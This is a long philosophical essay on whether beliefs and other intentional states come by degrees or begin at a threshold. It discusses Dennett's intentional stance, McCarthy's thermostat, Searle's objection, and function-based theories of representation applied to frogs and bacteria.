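# Whether beliefs and other intentional states arise gradually or at a threshold

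## What an intentional state is, and what having one by degrees could mean

An intentional state is a state of mind that is about something. Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are the usual examples. A person can believe that London is crowded, hope for snow or fear a particular dog. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and they have long disagreed over which things have it. Adult humans have it and stones do not, but dogs, insects, infants, thermostats and language models are less clear cases. Philosophers have used cases like these to argue over two questions. One is whether beliefs and other intentional states arise by degrees as a system's inner workings grow richer, or only once the system meets some condition, such as having a language or being conscious. The other is whether a full account of the mechanism inside a system shows that it has no beliefs.

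Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) gives the example that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and the philosopher Franz Brentano brought it back into use in 1874. It has little to do with acting on purpose, since intending to do something is only one intentional state, alongside believing, hoping, loving and hating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains.

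Aboutness is an odd relation because its object need not exist. Nobody can sit on a nonexistent chair, but people have held beliefs about the sea god Poseidon, and chemists once held beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist. Dennett and Haugeland argue that such states are about more than an idea in the person's head, since someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and still lacks what they want. The relation also depends on how one describes its object. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. Anyone who attributes a belief therefore has to choose words for it, which is difficult when the believer has no language.

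*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief, in the philosophers' sense, as the attitude of regarding something as true. A belief need not involve doubt, reflection or creeds; most people who can see a mug on the desk believe that there is a mug on the desk. The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be true. A desire can have the same content as a belief, but what counts as failure is different. Someone who believes that a snowstorm will soon end is mistaken if it goes on for a week, but someone who merely wants it to end soon has not made a mistake.

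A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be correct or mistaken about it. The possibility of mistake is the harder requirement to meet. Smoke is a sign of fire, for example, but it can't be mistaken about fire. If an audience sees smoke from a theatre's smoke machine and concludes that there is a fire, only the audience is mistaken. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that theories that try to explain mental content in terms of natural signs like this have had great trouble accounting for misrepresentation.

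Even when a state is an error, one can ask whose standard makes it one. Dennett and Haugeland describe an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight produces the same state, the machine has made a mistake. In Panama, the same machine would also accept quarter-balboas, which it cannot tell from quarters. Accepting an American quarter would then be the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. The machine's states have only derived intentionality, which means that what they are about depends on its owners and users, as with a road sign. Many philosophers hold that human minds have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else. Dennett and Haugeland both reject that contrast.

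A state can represent something without being a belief. A person who wonders whether it will rain, or wishes that it would, represents rain without expecting it. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, gives the example of drawing a map to explore a hypothesis about where some places are. The map represents the places as being there, but its maker is still waiting to see whether the consequences are credible. On most accounts, a representation is a belief because of the role it plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists the causes and effects that philosophers most often cite. Beliefs typically result from looking at things in good conditions and from reasoning from other beliefs, and they combine with desires to produce intentions and lead to sincere assertions. A state is belief-like if it has some of these causes and effects but it is disputed whether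 it has enough of them to be a belief.

### Four things "by degrees" can mean

The most familiar kind of degree is confidence, which philosophers call credence and measure from 0 to 1. A standard way to measure it is by the bets a person should accept. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Credence is not at issue here because, as Tang points out in *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, credences of 0.7 and 0.8 in the same proposition are different states with the same content, and a forecaster who is 60 per cent sure of rain has an intentional state just as much as one who is certain. Greater confidence may not even make a state more fully a belief. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery can be 99.99 per cent confident of losing and still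 treat the question as open, while believing outright, with less confidence, that her son is at school.

Intentional states can also differ by degree in how rich and specific their content is. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any grasp of what a doctor is, and over some years comes to understand it as an adult does. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose treatment the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, says that at some point the child half believes it. On his account, she can then rule out some of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor, but not others. She might know that he isn't a bus driver, for example, but be unable to rule out that he is a hospital porter. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, extends this idea from single beliefs to whole systems. The more ways a system has of sensing a thing and acting on it, the fewer other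 things its inner states could equally well be about.

A state can also have more or fewer of the typical features of belief, and have each one more or less fully. People with Capgras delusion insist that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them. Yet they often go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing person, so much of the behavior we would expect from such a belief is absent. Some philosophers conclude that the delusion is a belief, some that it is not, and some that it falls in between.

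Schwitzgebel (2001) argues in *In-Between Believing* that states between believing and not believing are common, and that they favour a view of belief as a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think, which a person can match more or less closely. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend against him the view that a belief is a stored representation, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, deny that in-between cases give the dispositional view any advantage. The disagreement matters because a representation seems to be either stored or not. If so, mixed behaviour has to come from something other than partial storage, such as a second state that conflicts with the first.

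Finally, there may be borderline cases, where the word "belief" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Keefe takes an example from Schwitzgebel, in which a man forgets the surname of a college neighbour over thirty years. During that time, he could sometimes recall it in the right circumstances but usually could not. This is better described as fading access to the name than as falling confidence. Having less of something does not by itself make a case borderline. A man of six foot nine is clearly tall although some people are taller, and an infant could clearly have beliefs even if they were far simpler than an adult's.

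These examples all concern people who have many other beliefs, so they show at most that a believer can half believe a particular thing. They don't show that a system can be halfway to having beliefs at all, just as a fluent speaker's half knowing a word doesn't show that a parrot half speaks the language.

### A gradual process and a gradual result

A system's complexity can grow slowly, as it does in evolution and child development, whether belief arises gradually or at a threshold. This is because the same steady process can produce both kinds of property. When a pan of water is heated steadily at sea level, its temperature rises gradually, but it boils only at about 100 degrees Celsius. Water at 90 degrees is hotter than water at 60, but neither is boiling even slightly. The gradualist therefore has to give some reason to think that belief is more like being hot than like boiling.

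Schwitzgebel (1999), in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, comes close to the quick inference. He argues that major cognitive developments are unlikely to happen in an instant, so children must often go through periods when they are between understanding something and failing to understand it. His examples are understanding that other people can have false beliefs and that an object continues to exist when out of sight. If "development" means the build-up of skills and memories behind the understanding, the conclusion does not yet follow. It would follow if understanding consisted in having enough of those skills, and a child who used the idea in some situations but not in others would be good evidence for that.

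In a passage quoted by Rakoczy (2010), the philosopher Donald Davidson describes a stage without thought and a later stage with it, both in the history of the species and in the life of a child. He says we lack "a satisfactory vocabulary for describing the intermediate steps". This allows for a gradual process, but calling an early step a small thought would misapply a word that belongs to the end of the process. A gradualist can reply that a gap in our vocabulary need not match a gap in nature, and that talk of partial belief may supply the missing vocabulary. Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, attributes the difficulty to Davidson's notion of thought, which she finds unsuited to explaining how thought emerges, and she looks for continuities instead.

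### The two questions

Gradualism is the view that systems have intentional states to a greater or lesser degree, with no sharp first case. Dennett is its best-known defender. His starting point is what he calls the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A system whose behaviour this practice predicts reliably and in quantity is, for him, a believer, and there is nothing more to being one. He finds ["no magic moment"](#)

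 between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it, only differences of degree, though very large ones. The view fits what biology suggests, since any candidate for the first believer had parents much like itself. Its burden lies at the bottom of the scale. A gradualist has to say why the simplest states are already slight beliefs, when they might be no more than the material from which beliefs later develop.

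The threshold view is that a system has no intentional states until it meets a stated condition, however complex it is otherwise. Davidson's condition is language. Other philosophers propose consciousness, or a certain inner structure, such as representations whose parts recombine as words do in sentences. The view is attractive because having a belief seems to involve several abilities that can't be had separately. Davidson holds that a belief has its content only within a network of other beliefs, and that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be false. Defenders have to explain why their condition matters more than its rivals. The condition may also come by degrees, since a child takes years to acquire a language. The threshold would then be vague, but it would still exist, because a system with no language at all would have no beliefs.

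Some of this dispute may be about words. The philosopher Fred Dretske takes beliefs to require an integrated set of representational systems, acquired partly through learning, that are ready to guide behaviour. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards exactly how rich the set must be as a matter of terminology. If he is right, two people could agree on everything a creature's inner states do and disagree only over whether to call them beliefs.

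The second question concerns mechanistic explanation, which accounts for behaviour by physical or computational causes, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Engineers who fully understand a simple device don't need to credit it with beliefs, and many people conclude that it has none. Dennett tests that conclusion with a thought experiment from Robert Nozick. Suppose Martian physicists could predict every human movement from the motions of particles, as engineers can predict a simple device. It would be strange if their arrival made human beliefs vanish. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could have placed the same order with countless different movements of fingers and voice, and the market would have responded in the same way. The opposing view is that once physical causes account for each movement, beliefs have nothing left to explain.

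The two questions are linked through complexity. Someone might deny that a simple device has beliefs on the grounds that its mechanism is plain to see. If understanding the mechanism is what rules out belief, then a robot could have beliefs for one observer and lack them for a cleverer one, a result that Dennett rejects. If having a complete mechanism rules out belief, and brains are mechanisms, then people have no beliefs either. That leaves the reply that the device's mechanism is too simple and the brain's is not. Anyone who gives this reply has to say whether belief increases with complexity or begins only at a certain amount or kind of it. A defender of a threshold can say instead that the device has no beliefs because it lacks language or consciousness, and that knowledge of its mechanism is only evidence of that lack.

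## Whether a thermostat can have beliefs

The thermostat is about the simplest device to which anyone has seriously attributed beliefs. It senses one thing and controls one thing, and most people could learn how it works in a few minutes. John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, chose it for its simplicity, which makes it easy to see what attributing a belief to it involves. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) readily admits that nobody needs the idea of belief to understand a thermostat. He also meant the example partly to provoke people who thought it was sloppy to talk about machines this way.

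### McCarthy's definition

If we know the inner states of a machine, we can define a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine, in state s, believes the sentence p. The sentences can be in any convenient language, and the machine need not contain anything like them. McCarthy can therefore discuss the beliefs of dogs and thermostats without supposing that either uses English.

Anyone can make up such a dictionary, so McCarthy needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Because he doubts that any single formula could pick out the beliefs of every possible machine, he offers what he calls a second-order definition, which applies to predicates like B and not directly to machines. He writes it as β(W, M, B), meaning that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. B is good if it fits our idea of what M would believe in its situation, even if those beliefs are false.

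Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heat on when the room falls to 19 degrees, turns it off at 21, and leaves it as it is in between. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to this thermostat, one for each range: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs. McCarthy adds that we need not credit it with the concept of being too cold, since the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language and not of the thermostat's.

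He judges a candidate B by several criteria, and the thermostat meets most of them to a limited extent. Beliefs should change reasonably, through inference, observation or being told something, and the thermostat's beliefs change only with the temperature it senses. They should be as consistent as possible, which is easy for a device that believes one thing about the room at a time. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and the thermostat does this well, since it calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold. If a machine makes assertions, they should express its beliefs unless it has a reason to lie, but the thermostat makes no assertions and only sends commands to the furnace.

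McCarthy also wants a set of beliefs to include the more obvious consequences of its members, and the thermostat does worse on this criterion. A room that is too cold obviously isn't too hot, but the thermostat's three beliefs don't include the belief that the room isn't too hot. McCarthy remarks only that the thermostat does no reasoning.

His final criterion, economy, gives a reason to leave out extra beliefs. Suppose B1 and B2 are dictionaries for the same machine. B2(s, p) is true whenever B1(s, p) is, but B2 also contains some further beliefs. If B1 accounts for every change of state and every output that B2 accounts for, then B1 is better. We could credit the thermostat with a permanent belief that Wellington won at Waterloo without contradicting its behaviour, but the belief would account for nothing, so by economy we should leave it out. The same reasoning removes every belief from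 a stone that never changes or does anything, because there is nothing to account for and an empty dictionary does as well as any other.

The test of economy compares sets of beliefs only with each other, not with a description of the thermostat's mechanism, which explains the same behaviour without any beliefs. McCarthy doesn't treat the two kinds of description as rivals, and he is willing to attribute beliefs to a program even when we have its full code.

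### Rival dictionaries

Two different dictionaries might meet the criteria equally well, and it would then be unclear what the machine believed. McCarthy thinks this will rarely happen, and he compares the problem to solving a cryptogram. A three-letter coded message could stand for "cat", "dog" or many other words, but a codebreaker who finds a key that turns a page-long message into sensible English can be almost certain that no other key would do so. The codebreaker can be this confident without proof because two different solutions almost never turn up except for very short messages. Similarly, the more a machine does, the harder it is to find two unrelated sets of beliefs that both make sense of it.

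A thermostat, like a very short coded message, can be read in more than one way. McCarthy describes a second dictionary for it, in which it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He says that it is not clear which dictionary is better, though the second would be useful to someone who wanted to allow for errors in the thermometer. Elsewhere in the paper, he proposes that a machine believes a sentence only if every reasonably good dictionary includes it. In a cold room, the first dictionary contains "The room is too cold", while the second contains something like "It is 18 degrees" and "It should be 20 degrees". They have no sentence in common unless we add the obvious consequences, which would make the dictionaries less economical. By McCarthy's own rule, then, it is doubtful whether the thermostat has any particular belief, even though he thinks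 we may properly ascribe beliefs to it.

McCarthy's practical case is stronger. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact, a valve had stuck, so the controller couldn't shut off the hot water. Talk of belief still helped him list the possible faults before anyone had opened the system. He would even say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so might help someone mend it. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) gives the example of telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The child already knows what it is to fool someone, and so can predict that the furnace will go off.

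A description in terms of beliefs can also apply to many different mechanisms. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and McCarthy notes that the beliefs he ascribes to them vary less than their internal parts. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses the thermostat to introduce a stricter test, the unity condition. Under this condition, ascriptions of belief must group together behaviour that no single mechanistic explanation groups.

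McCarthy rejects the simple gradualist view that belief increases as machines become more complex. In a note, he points out that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would need numbers if every collection had only one member, but a theory of numbers works best if it includes the simplest cases. One is as much a number as a million is, so on this analogy a thermostat has very few beliefs, but each of them is fully a belief. A gradualist who thinks that the thermostat only slightly believes that the room is cold needs a different argument, and Dennett's is the best known.

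### Dennett's three stances and the lectern

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what we know of its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. If we fill the clock with liquid helium, though, we have to use the physical stance.

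We use the intentional stance when we work out what a thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose, and then predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess computer. The best ones had become so complicated that even their designers couldn't predict their moves by following the program, but an opponent could still predict them fairly well by working out which move was best. The stance also works on animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without any special knowledge of mice.

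At that time, Dennett thought it made no difference whether we called the computer's states beliefs or something more cautious, such as "belief-analogues", because our predictions would be the same. This is easy to accept, since it concerns only what is useful. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made the much bolder claim that there is nothing more to being a believer than being predictable in this way.

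The bolder claim seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett uses the lectern in front of him as an example. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If successfully predicting something's behaviour in this way makes it a believer, then the lectern is a believer, and so is everything else.

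Dennett replies that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often lets us make predictions that we could not practically make any other way.

This reply deals with the lectern, but it is awkward for the thermostat. Dennett concedes that engineers can understand a thermostat without the intentional stance, which is only a convenience for other people. But he also holds that whether something is a believer doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, so he can't conclude that the thermostat has no beliefs for engineers. Some fact about the lectern itself must therefore exclude it, not merely what we knew beforehand. McCarthy's economy criterion suggests such a fact. The lectern does the same thing whatever happens around it, so there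 are no differences in its behaviour for a belief to explain. A thermostat behaves differently in cold and hot rooms, which is a real difference but a very small one on which to base the claim that it has beliefs.

### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett's argument that belief comes by degrees starts with the thermostat. He first allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, then objects that this is too generous because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. In his view, we can say only that it can believe that some thing, A, is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make A more F. The same mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler.

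He then adds to the device piece by piece. He gives it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. He gives it some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He also gives it more to do, such as choosing a fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs.

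An invented example shows how the narrowing works. In it, the device could be controlling any of eight things: the water level in a tank, the speed of a train, or the temperature of an oven, an aquarium, a control room deep underground, a railway carriage heated by its locomotive, a house, or an identical house next door. An interpretation remains possible if the device would do that job properly without any change to its inner organisation.

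| What the device has | What the job must provide | Interpretations left |
|---|---|---|
| One reading and one switch | Something that rises when the switch is on | 8: all of them |
| A general-purpose camera as well | People who huddle and shiver when the reading is low | 4: the control room, the carriage and both houses |
| Facts about places and seasons as well | Lower readings in cold places in winter | 3: the carriage and both houses |
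| The ability to choose and buy boiler fuel as well | A boiler, and dealers who supply it | 2: both houses |

The number of jobs left at each stage depends on which ones we listed, but it can never go up, because each addition to the device brings a new requirement and keeps the old ones. The camera rules out so many jobs because it is general-purpose. If Dennett had added only a second switch that closed whenever the reading was low, the device could still have controlled a water tank, with a float alarm taking the place of the shivering people. He therefore insists on a visual system with many uses, which would need a far more complicated interior than a detector of shivering objects.

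The last two interpretations also illustrate a limit that Dennett accepts. However much we add to the device, its inner organisation never strictly rules out an exact duplicate of the house somewhere else, and its states are ultimately about one house because it is in that house. In practice, though, a rich enough device fits almost nowhere but its actual surroundings. If someone moved it to a water tank, its senses would register the change and its state would change, while the bare thermostat would carry on as before. Dennett says that at that stage we credit the device with beliefs about heat and about this very room.

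Dennett says there is no magic moment in the progression from thermostats to people. A bare thermostat has an undemanding representation of the world, household robots would have more demanding ones, and ours are more demanding still.

### More belief, or only more definite content

Each addition to Dennett's device reduces the number of things it could be for, but that number may not measure belief. The cuts in a door key narrow what the key could be for in much the same way, and a key has no beliefs about its lock. If a key has six cuts, each at one of five depths, there are 15,625 possible locks. If we know the depth of one cut, a fifth of those locks could still match the key, and if we know all six, only one could.

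Dennett answers that an inner feature counts as a representation only through its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system, his term for something whose behaviour we can predict by taking the intentional stance. A key doesn't regulate anything, so it is no better a candidate than the lectern. But then the narrowing isn't what makes a state a belief. If the thermostat's state is a belief because the stance works on thermostats, it was one before Dennett added anything. The additions turned it from a belief about whatever the device was attached to into a belief about heat.

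Human cases suggest the same thing. A villager in 1600 could not have distinguished water from many imaginable substitutes that a modern chemist would detect at once, so more interpretations fit the villager's inner states than the chemist's. But the villager believed there was water in the well just as fully as the chemist would. A drop in the number of interpretations that fit a state is therefore evidence only that its content is more definite, not that it is more fully a belief.

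A gradualist can strengthen the argument by pointing to other effects of the additions. We can predict far more behavior by treating the enriched device as rational, and Dennett's definition of a believer refers to the quantity of such predictions as well as their reliability. The device's states can also follow from other states and serve as premises for further conclusions, as human beliefs do. If a state counts as a belief by having enough of these typical features, then the device's states come closer to being beliefs as Dennett adds to it.

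But this version of the argument also gives defenders of a threshold a place to put it. The bare thermostat makes no inferences, whereas the device that knows its geography combines "Winnipeg" with "December" and concludes that it is probably somewhere cold. Someone who thinks a state can't be a belief unless it can combine with others in reasoning will say that belief became possible at this step and that the earlier states were only signals. Dennett could reply that one crude inference is a small thing to make the difference between having beliefs and having none. That is a reasonable doubt about this threshold, but the series doesn't rule the threshold out. Dennett has shown that content can become more definite without a sharp beginning, but this establishes the same for belief only if we already agree that the bare thermostat's state is a slight belief.

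### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought that the thermostat, the simplest case in the series, was enough to discredit the whole approach. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asks readers to take seriously the idea that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that their spouses and children do. Real beliefs have content and can be right or wrong about the world. They can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and Searle thinks a thermostat isn't even a candidate for such states. If it had beliefs, he argues, so would the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch. Minds would be everywhere, and the theory could no longer distinguish a mind from a thermostat or a liver, a difference that a theory of mind should explain.

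Searle accepts that some mental states come in degrees. He says he understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, while his car and his adding machine understand nothing. When we say that an automatic door knows when to open, he thinks we are speaking metaphorically, as we naturally do about tools that serve our purposes. So on his view, differences of degree exist only among things that have minds, and having a mind depends on the causal powers of the brain.

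Searle acknowledges that he gives no argument that thermostats lack beliefs. He treats it as one of the facts that the study of the mind starts from, and holds that any theory that denies it is false. Some judgements have to be starting points like this, since otherwise nothing could count against a theory of belief. But people have given up judgements that once seemed equally secure, such as that whales are fish, when a theory that contradicted them explained enough other things. So the oddness of saying that a thermostat has beliefs is evidence against Dennett's and McCarthy's views, but it doesn't refute them.

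McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He said he had never held that all machinery has beliefs, and he excluded telephones, light switches and calculators. In his view, we can usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and when the beliefs meet criteria like those he gave in 1979. He said thermostats are sometimes such systems.

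McCarthy's criteria may not deliver this result. We could say that a light switch believes that someone wants light when it is up and that nobody does when it is down, and that its goal is to give people what they want. Its beliefs would change with what happens to it, they would be consistent, and it would act on them. If a cat flipped the switch, we could even say that the switch had a false belief. The criteria exclude the switch because nobody would find this description useful, but usefulness depends on who is asking. An engineer might have no more use for the thermostat's beliefs than the rest of us have for the switch's. Searle had warned against this, because he holds that the difference between minds and other things can't depend on the observer. McCarthy would do better to point to a difference between the devices. A thermostat acts to correct the condition it senses, whether the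 cold comes from an open window or a frosty night. Attributing a goal to it therefore helps explain its behavior in a way that attributing one to a switch does not.

*Web of properties bleggs rubes thermostats and beliefs*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, explains the dispute by distinguishing McCarthy's narrow concept of belief from Searle's broad one, which includes a whole web of properties that human beliefs usually have. The post partly sides with Searle, because it argues that a machine that met only the narrow definition probably couldn't reason as people do. But it suggests that a machine probably wouldn't need the entire web, and that the more of it a machine had, the more likely it would be to reason like a person. The post reduces McCarthy's concept to an inner state that varies with some outside fact, although he also requires rational action, consistency and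 economy. Still, the idea of a web is useful to a gradualist, because a state could have some of the properties on Searle's list without having them all. A thermostat's state, for example, can be right or wrong about the room, at least by our standards, but it can't be anxious, dogmatic or superstitious.

Two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them, as a hot day and a cold day do, so the gradualist can answer the charge that the theory has lost the difference between minds and other things. Dennett thinks the gap between thermostats and people is so wide that understanding how a thermostat works tells us very little about how a person does. People have vastly more beliefs, reason from one to another, and have beliefs about their beliefs, and their inner states would fit hardly any surroundings but their own.

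This is a good answer about thermostats and people, but Searle also mentioned livers. A liver helps keep blood sugar within limits by storing sugar when there is too much and releasing it when there is too little. It corrects a condition much as a thermostat does, and it is at least as complicated. A gradualist who gives the thermostat a few slight beliefs therefore seems bound to give the liver some as well. The gradualist could instead require something more than regulation for any belief at all, but that would mean accepting a threshold, even if a vague one.

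## Where representation begins in frogs and bacteria

A liver regulates blood sugar much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, yet hardly anyone would say it has even a slight belief. Perhaps it lacks an inner state that represents something. Philosophers looking for the simplest representations have argued mostly about a bacterium that steers by a magnetic field and a frog that snaps at flies. Biologists understand both mechanisms fairly well, but philosophers disagree about whether anything in them is about the outside world and, if so, what it is about.

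### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Some marine bacteria cannot survive in water with much oxygen. Each contains a row of tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which aligns the cell with the surrounding magnetic field like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's field slopes downward towards the north, so a cell that swims towards magnetic north also swims down, into mud that contains little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet near the water can lead the bacterium up towards the surface, where the oxygen kills it.

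Dretske hoped that this might be a very simple case of a creature getting something wrong. In his terms, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, because a state that occurs without C doesn't indicate C. Dretske therefore defined a representation as a state that has the function of indicating something. Functions leave room for failure, since a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. Most philosophers in this tradition hold that a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to favour them. A part can also lose a function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings, but they no longer have the function of flight.

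The difficulty is that we can describe the function of the magnetosomes in two ways. They helped earlier bacteria by pointing them towards magnetic north, and so away from oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction away from oxygen, the bar magnet produces a false representation. If it is to indicate magnetic north, the bacterium is right about where the local magnetic north is, though it still dies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) recounts, Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error. A second sensor wouldn't help, because if the bacterium could also detect dim light, its state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light".

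In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature with definite representations must be able to learn any number of new cues to the same thing. Its state could not then be about a fixed list of cues. This condition sets a threshold that the bacterium does not meet. But it also seems to exclude any perception an animal is born with, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement. He still held that an animal has to learn before it can have the kind of content that explains behaviour.

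Real magnetic bacteria are more complex than the philosophers' example. Many also sense oxygen, and the magnetic field mainly lets them search up and down a line instead of in every direction.

### What the frog's signal is about

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded when a small object, taking up three degrees of the visual field or less, passed through the area the fibre covered. Changes in the general lighting had no effect. A large dark square produced no response if it came in edge first, but a good one if it came in corner first. When a whole pattern of dots moved together, the fibres hardly responded, but when one dot moved against the others, they responded as though it were moving alone. Lettvin and colleagues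 were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers". A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, and it will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect.

Ruth Millikan, whose theory of representation is probably the best known of those based on function, works out what such a signal is about from how the frog uses it. She treats a representation as a message from a producer, here the visual system, to a consumer, here the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The tongue mechanism's function is to get food into the frog. For it to do this in the usual way for the frog's ancestors, the signals had to correspond to food, so the content is that there is food at that place and time. A frog that snaps at a speck of dust has a false representation. By the same method, the bacterium's state is about the way to low oxygen, and the bar magnet does cause a false representation.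 Millikan doesn't require the signal to guarantee food, as Dretske's indication would, only that food was there often enough for frogs to benefit.

Karen Neander looked instead at the system that produces the representation. On her view, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured an ability that no frog ever had. It favoured responding to things that were small, dark and moving, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. Light reflected from these things also causes the state, but Neander excluded the light from the content because the frog responds to it only as a means of responding to the things themselves. A healthy frog that snaps at dust is therefore making no visual mistake. But a frog can misrepresent if its thalamus,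 a part of the brain, is damaged. It may then try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

Nicholas Agar combines these proposals, so that the signal is about small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez also takes a position between them, but prefers something close to "fly", because being a fly explains why smallness, darkness and food value so often occur together. The table shows what each proposal implies if a speck of dust, a small, dark, edible beetle or a pale, edible grub triggers the signal.

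| Content of the signal | Speck of dust | Edible beetle | Pale edible grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly (Martínez) | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Food (Millikan) | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |

All four rows fit the frog's behaviour, so observing the frog can't show which is right. The choice depends on what we want an account of content to explain. Paul Pietroski illustrated this with an invented species, the kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things produce. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because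 it was useful for leading kimu to places without them. Pietroski finds this very hard to believe, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

Millikan accepts the consequence. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But wanting to see red seems reason enough, and it also predicts what the kimu will do about the flag. The content Neander assigns is likewise more useful to a scientist who wants to know how a frog picks out its prey, since standard theories of vision hold that we detect an object's surface features before anything deeper. The content Millikan assigns better explains why frogs have the mechanism at all. But if each is right for its own purpose, we seem to be choosing the content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection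 against function-based theories in general, arguing that content is not a natural fact about the frog if it depends on how we choose to describe a function.

Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, thinks there are even more candidates for what the frog's signal represents. Catching a fly helps a frog only if it swallows the fly, swallowing helps only if nutrients reach the blood, and none of this matters for evolution unless the frog has offspring. The signal could be about any of these. If frogs had desires, we could settle the matter by asking which desire the frog was acting on, since a desire to catch a fly differs from a desire to fill one's stomach. Papineau concludes that simpler states have content only relative to the biological system in which we consider them, although he later proposed an account that covers simple creatures as well. Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content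 of the frog's signal indefinite, and Karl Bergman compares this indefiniteness to ordinary vagueness.

That would suit a gradualist, who could say that frogs' states have rather indefinite contents and people's have more definite ones. But as with the enriched thermostat, a state's content can be more or less definite without the state being more or less of a representation.

### How much these theories let in

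Theories like Millikan's count very simple states as representations because they require only a state, a producer of that state, and a consumer that can do its job in the usual way only if the state matches the world. These conditions arguably hold in every living thing, and even the liver may qualify as a consumer. When blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin and the liver responds by storing sugar, which is useful only if there is too much of it. If the pancreas is the producer and the liver a consumer, then insulin represents high blood sugar. Papineau mentions talk of "chemical messengers" in the blood as language that philosophers should hesitate to take literally.

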